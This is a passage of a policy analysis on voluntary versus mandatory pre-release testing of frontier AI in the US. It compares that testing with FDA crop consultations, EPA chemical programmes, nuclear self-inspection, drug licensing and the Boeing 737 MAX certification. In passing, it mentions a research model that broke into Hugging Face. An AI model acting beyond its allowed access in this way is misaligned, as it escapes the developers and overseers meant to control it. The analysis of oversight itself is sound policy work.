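Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies, which could produce some of the information that voluntary agreements don't. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a law. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

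With those numbers, a bill is more likely to pass if Trump would sign it or enough Republicans would find it hard to oppose. Pressure from voters may help. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the poll combined two issues, and voters who are angry about a local data centre don't necessarily support licensing models. Committee leaders also want to protect their jurisdiction, and some have lobbied against a special House panel on AI that might have agreed on one bill faster.

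Even if Congress passed a law quickly, voluntary testing would remain in place for some time. If the SAFE AI Act passed in June 2027, its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other rules would not begin until December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.

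## What other industries show

Other American industries have relied on voluntary safety checks for decades, with participation ranging from almost every company to hardly any. Medicines and airliners need official approval. This has kept dangerous products off the market, but it has also caused long delays and sometimes failed. AI differs from all of these industries, but their records help show what a voluntary check needs to succeed and how compulsory approval can go wrong.

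### Crop developers who always consult

Changing a plant's genes can make it resist insects or tolerate weedkiller, but it might also add a toxin or an allergen. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began inviting developers to consult it before selling food from such crops. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the process. The developer tests the plant and sends the FDA a summary of the results. The summary explains where the new genetic material came from, whether anything new in the food could be toxic or allergenic, and how the food compares with the ordinary version. FDA scientists may ask for more information. Once they are satisfied, they write to the developer that they have no further questions.

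By November 2015, developers had completed 108 consultations on more than 150 varieties. FDA officials knew of no product meant for sale that had skipped consultation. Companies had commercial and legal reasons to take part.

The American biotechnology industry recognised in the early 1990s that it needed FDA oversight for the public to trust its food, according to GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002). A loss of confidence among buyers could do great damage. In August 2006, the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of an engineered rice it still regulated had got into ordinary rice. Several countries then refused American rice, putting a $1.3 billion export trade at risk, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008).

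The law also gave developers little reason to avoid the FDA, which can ask a court to remove unsafe food from sale and penalise the seller. If a crop contains a new substance that is not "generally recognised as safe", the company needs FDA approval before selling it, as the seed trade association ASTA (2026) explains. A company that skipped the consultation would risk officials later deciding that its substance had needed approval. The consultation was voluntary, but it was part of a largely compulsory system in which many developers also had to satisfy two other agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register any crop that makes its own pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture restricts many engineered plants until it has assessed whether they could harm other plants.

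Even under this successful scheme, developers did not always give the FDA the data it asked for. *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, a report by Gurian-Sherman for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 14 of the first 53 consultation files. FDA scientists had asked for more data in six cases, and in three of them the developer did not provide it. Monsanto, for example, had no data on the nutrients in one corn variety's leaves and stalks, which farmers feed to cattle. The FDA ended that consultation with a letter that covered only the grain. The other two companies were Ciba-Geigy and Dow AgroSciences, according to the center's *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*.

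Gurian-Sherman also found obvious errors in three files that FDA reviewers had missed. His sample was small, his group wanted mandatory approval, and he accepted that the crops on sale appeared safe. But the missing data are a serious weakness, because he thought companies could have produced them cheaply and quickly. CAISI could easily have the same problem, since NIST has not announced any requirement that developers hand over their own test results. GAO recommended in 2002 that the FDA check companies' data at random, and the FDA agreed.

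The consultations also came too late to deal with escapes. GAO counted six cases between 2000 and 2008 in which regulated crops got into the food or animal feed supply. It found no evidence that they harmed anyone's health, although some caused farmers and exporters to lose a lot of trade. Inspectors could not visit every field trial, and developers themselves detected most violations. A review tied to the date of sale does not cover escapes before that date, just as American testing did not cover the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

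In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it before selling a new crop. Representatives of grocery manufacturers and the rice industry supported compulsory checks, but by July 2008 the FDA had not adopted the rule because officials thought the existing system of voluntary consultations was working. The agency still runs those consultations and now also offers voluntary meetings about genome-edited plants, according to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*.

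The FDA's voluntary system is the best precedent for voluntary testing, though it is stronger evidence about participation than about safety. Even if none of the first 108 products did any harm, that could have been luck. If each had a 2.7% chance of being harmful, all 108 would still be harmless about one time in twenty. The experts GAO consulted also thought it technically impossible to track the health effects of these foods separately from those of ordinary ones. No developer is known to have wanted to sell a crop that the FDA considered dangerous, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked in that case.

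### Two programmes that companies could safely ignore

The EPA had much less success with nanoscale materials, which contain particles or structures smaller than 100 nanometres. Their size makes them useful but may also change how they affect people and the environment. In January 2008 the agency asked companies to report what they knew about the materials they made or used. It also invited them to join a second, more demanding part of the programme and pay for new safety tests.

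EPA officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at more than 30 meetings. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 nanoscale materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had joined the program's second part. The agency estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale. Few reports included toxicity studies.

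Even the figure of 123 overstates the reports' coverage. About 50 of the materials came from a single supplier, Strem Chemicals, whose list included many varieties of gold particle. EPA staff grouped materials by their basic chemical and found 91 chemicals that companies were probably using commercially. The reports covered 28 of these, and for 13 of the 28 they described only research products. The agency warned that its comparison relied on imperfect databases, but their flaws can't explain most of a gap this large.

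The EPA still called the programme successful because it had learned how companies handled these materials, and the reports covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing project had chosen as most important. This is a fair defence of the programme as research but a poor one of it as oversight, because a regulator most needs to hear from companies that would rather not report. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) reached a harsher conclusion.

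Companies that stayed out of the programme faced no penalty, while those that took part risked revealing that they were breaking existing rules, as the law firm Hunton & Williams (2008) warned its clients at the launch. The EPA later reported that the programme had helped it identify several companies that should have notified it before making certain new materials. The agency was right to pursue them, but companies' lawyers would have seen a reason not to report. In 2017 the EPA required companies to report on these materials.

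Another EPA programme began with much better participation. In December 2000 the agency asked manufacturers to provide data on the risks that 23 chemicals posed to children, and 35 companies and 10 groups of manufacturers agreed to sponsor 20 of them. Sponsors would first submit existing data, which an outside panel would review. The EPA would then decide whether it needed more detailed studies, and could ask for up to three rounds of increasingly detailed information.

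Ten years later the EPA had enough data on only six chemicals, according to its Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011).

| What happened | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| No company sponsored the chemical | 3 |
| The sponsor never sent the first set of data | 5 |
| The sponsor did not provide the further studies that the EPA requested | 7 |
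| The EPA never decided whether it needed more data | 2 |
| The EPA received enough data | 6 |

Some of these failures have innocent explanations. Of the three chemicals without a sponsor, one was a pesticide covered by a different law, and companies had stopped making the other two. Five sponsors sent nothing after the EPA stopped paying for the outside panels and expected the sponsors to pay. But the EPA had also chosen chemicals that were already heavily studied, so that the work would go quickly. It left out bisphenol A, used in baby bottles, and phthalates, used in toys.

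Neither the chemicals' sponsors nor the EPA had binding deadlines. Sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to submit their first data, three years longer than the EPA expected. The agency took almost three years to decide what else it needed to know about one flame retardant. It had not assessed the risk to children from any of the six chemicals for which it had enough data.

The EPA had the legal power to order tests, and when it announced the programme, it said it would consider doing so for any chemical that companies didn't sponsor. It never ordered tests of those chemicals, because officials found the procedure slow and burdensome. They first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people could be exposed to it, that existing data were inadequate, and that new tests were necessary. Since 1976 the agency had required tests of only about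 200 existing chemicals, out of roughly 84,000 on the market.

It came closest to using this power with the same flame retardant. Officials sought a binding agreement on testing, but before they could issue an order, the sponsor promised to take the chemical off the market. This is only one case, but it suggests that a credible threat might have changed other companies' behaviour too.

The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency "could not achieve children's health goals with a voluntary program". The Office's evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because better officials could have set deadlines, chosen more worrying chemicals and answered on time while keeping the programme voluntary. But the sponsors of seven chemicals did not provide further studies. Asking them again was unlikely to help, and the EPA never used its power to order the tests.

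### Inspectors who work for the industry

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies built a much tougher voluntary system by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each power station. The companies pay for it, and top executives from every station take part, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The inspectors' criticism is harsh but private, and a chief executive hears about his own plant's failings in front of people whose respect he wants.

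Nuclear companies have strong reasons to stay in INPO. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government's nuclear regulator, says membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He adds that federal law makes nuclear companies share the cost of a serious accident at any American plant. Each company therefore has a financial stake in how well the others run their reactors. Another meltdown could also turn the public against all of them.

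American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Better-run plants break down less, so INPO probably contributed to the increase. But companies also earned more by keeping their plants running, and time in operation is only an indirect measure of safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) counted 14 special inspections that the regulator launched in 2010 after troubling events, equipment problems and security failings.

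INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can shut them down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's private criticism of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had far more force once the NRC had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

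INPO and the NRC still work closely together. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) went to the NRC's commissioners for comment, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Because INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, it is a good argument for letting an industry inspect itself in addition to having a regulator.

The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker incentives. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. Their trade association required members to sign up, but for years nobody independently checked whether they followed the principles. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the pollution of members and non-members between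 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The scheme may have attracted polluters that wanted a better reputation. The industry later added outside certification.

### What compulsory approval did for medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Officials had to rely on a labelling law to remove an unsafe medicine, much as the Commerce Department used an export law to stop Fable 5.

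Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. A company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a deadline the agency could extend. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States.

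This is perhaps the best argument for a power to block a product. Merrell believed in its drug and pressed Kelsey to approve it, so a request for a voluntary delay would probably have failed. But the approval system did not cover trials on patients. Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and some of the 17 mothers took these samples. In 1962, Congress regulated such trials, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and replaced the automatic deadline with a rule that the FDA had to approve each drug.

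The new law may have been very expensive. Sam Peltzman, an economist, calculated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. His statistical model predicted that the earlier rate would have continued without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to it. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

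Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. The decline also occurred outside the United States. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain during the 1960s. The American figure fell about sixfold and the British one about threefold. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law halved research productivity, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole sixfold fall.

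Counting new drugs also gives an ineffective drug the same weight as a cure. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and found about three in ten ineffective. Peltzman argued that doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that didn't work, so the law saved patients little. His critics doubted that doctors could identify those drugs so quickly without proper trials.

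In Britain, a government committee with no legal powers assessed new drugs from 1964, and the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not sell a drug against its advice. Parliament passed a law in 1968 to replace this system with licensing. The voluntary review was a useful stopgap while the government prepared a permanent system, but it had the advantage that companies had just seen from thalidomide how much a bad product could harm their industry.

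Much of the delay in the United States came from a staff shortage. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The typical time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.1% in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could be due to chance.

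The FDA's review deadlines may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. FDA staff disputed the paper's data. If its findings are right, officials tend to say yes when time is running out, which is a reason to worry about Gottheimer's 60-day limit on NSA reviews.

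Fees could help AI testers too. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, CAISI's budget would rise from $10 million to $40 million. For the imaginary model that earns $10 billion a year, $5 million is less than five hours of sales, so a company would gain from paying if the extra staff shortened its review by even one day. But testers could come to depend on the companies they examine. Congress reduced this risk for drug reviewers by making the fees compulsory, so a company cannot stop paying a reviewer it dislikes.

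### When the regulator relies on the manufacturer

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a regulator can miss even with full legal powers. A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had left Boeing to approve 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX near the start of the project, and 79 by November 2016.

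Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. During development, the company made the software much more powerful and let it operate at low speeds. FAA engineers who had assessed the earlier version did not get a full account of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of pilots' manuals.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

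The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on Boeing, for rushing to compete with Airbus and withholding important information, and on the FAA, for supervising Boeing badly. Opponents of a new AI agency can reasonably point out that licensing did not prevent either crash. But the FAA failed because it depended on Boeing for information and expertise, and voluntary AI testing depends even more on the company being tested.

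Legal power made a difference after the second crash. The FAA grounded the MAX, though later than China and the European Union, and kept it out of service for 20 months until Boeing had fixed the software and the agency had checked the work. Congress then tightened the rules for manufacturers' employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had also relied on such employees during a decade in which American passenger airlines had almost no fatal accidents, so delegating work to a manufacturer is not always a mistake, but it becomes dangerous when the regulator can no longer tell whether the manufacturer is right.

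Several American AI proposals would similarly delegate to evaluators inside companies or to private auditors. The change to Boeing's software is a warning for them because, as with GPT-5.5, an evaluator may examine a version that the developer then changes. A rule that reopens the review after every important change would help, provided someone other than the developer decides which changes are important.

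### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The four main voluntary programmes suggest five conditions that help such a system work. The last column shows where American pre-release testing stood on each in early December 2026.

| Condition | Engineered crops | Nanoscale materials | Children's chemicals | Nuclear inspections | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and visible companies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
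| Buyers or insurers who want the check | Yes | No sign | No sign | Yes | Little sign |
| A legal power that officials can readily use | Yes | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Published results | Partly | Partly | Yes, but hard to understand | No | Rarely |
| Enough capable staff | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Four cases cannot prove which conditions are necessary, but they rule out some simple answers. Having few companies is not enough, because the EPA's programme disappointed even though the agency knew exactly who made the 23 chemicals. Publication isn't essential either, since INPO keeps its criticism private and companies still take it seriously. The two programmes that companies took seriously had customers or insurers who cared about the result and a regulator ready to act if the voluntary check failed, while the two that disappointed had neither.

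Frontier AI does have few companies. CAISI's agreements cover five developers, and their major model launches are easy to notice. Officials would find it harder to notice a model that a company used only internally, or a new developer that grew quickly. Chinese developers have no agreement with CAISI.

Buyers put little visible pressure on AI developers to take part. Foreign importers could refuse American rice, and insurers could refuse to cover a nuclear plant, but no large group of customers appears to insist on a CAISI evaluation before buying an AI model. They would struggle to do so now, because CAISI does not tell them which models it has tested. Letters like the FDA's would be an easy remedy. CAISI could confirm publicly that it had finished testing a particular version and had no further questions, without revealing the tests. Banks, hospitals and the government could then refuse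 to buy a model without such a letter.

Customers might mistake such a letter for a guarantee, and a developer might sue if CAISI refused to issue one. CAISI would also have to decide when it had no further questions, which is close to deciding that a model is safe enough. The FDA has an easier task because it can compare an engineered tomato with an ordinary one that people have eaten for centuries. Comparing a new AI model with last year's provides much weaker evidence of safety, since last year's model may have been dangerous too.

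Officials have legal powers in reserve, but these powers are poorly suited to the job. The EPA's power to order tests was so slow that companies could ignore it. The export controls on Fable 5 took effect within hours, but they rested on a doubtful reading of the law and cut off every customer. The FDA, by contrast, can act against a single unsafe food under a law Congress wrote for that purpose, so developers usually take even a question from its scientists seriously. Still, half of the companies in Gurian-Sherman's small sample that received such questions did not fully answer them.

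Whether a government tester publishes its results and has enough staff is partly the government's choice. UK AISI has published useful findings about named models, and CAISI did so for DeepSeek. Money would help CAISI hire more people, but the FAA's experience suggests that it also needs enough in-house experts to challenge what companies tell it. The shortage of such experts is worse in AI because developers can pay them far more.

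AI models differ from medicines most clearly in how quickly they are replaced. A drug remains the same chemical for decades, and a patent gives its maker years to recover the cost of a delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and UK AISI had tested two later generations by 1 December. If a review of GPT-5.6 had begun on its release date and taken 14 months, like an ordinary drug approval in 2001, it would have ended in September 2027, when few customers would still have wanted the model. A licensing system for AI would need to complete reviews in weeks and repeat them when a model changed.

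AI also lacks the settled standards that drug and aircraft regulators rely on. A drug trial can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who didn't, and engineers know how much force a wing must withstand, but AI testers have no agreed pass mark. This makes it harder to write a fair rule for approval and makes a voluntary check less reliable, because a developer that disagrees with a finding can always dispute the method.

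Competition weakens the comparison with nuclear power. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the details of how they train models. A disaster caused by one developer might still hurt them all, but a smaller accident could send that developer's customers to its rivals. Congress could change that by making large developers share the cost of a serious accident, as nuclear companies do. Each would then have a financial reason to care whether the others took testing seriously.
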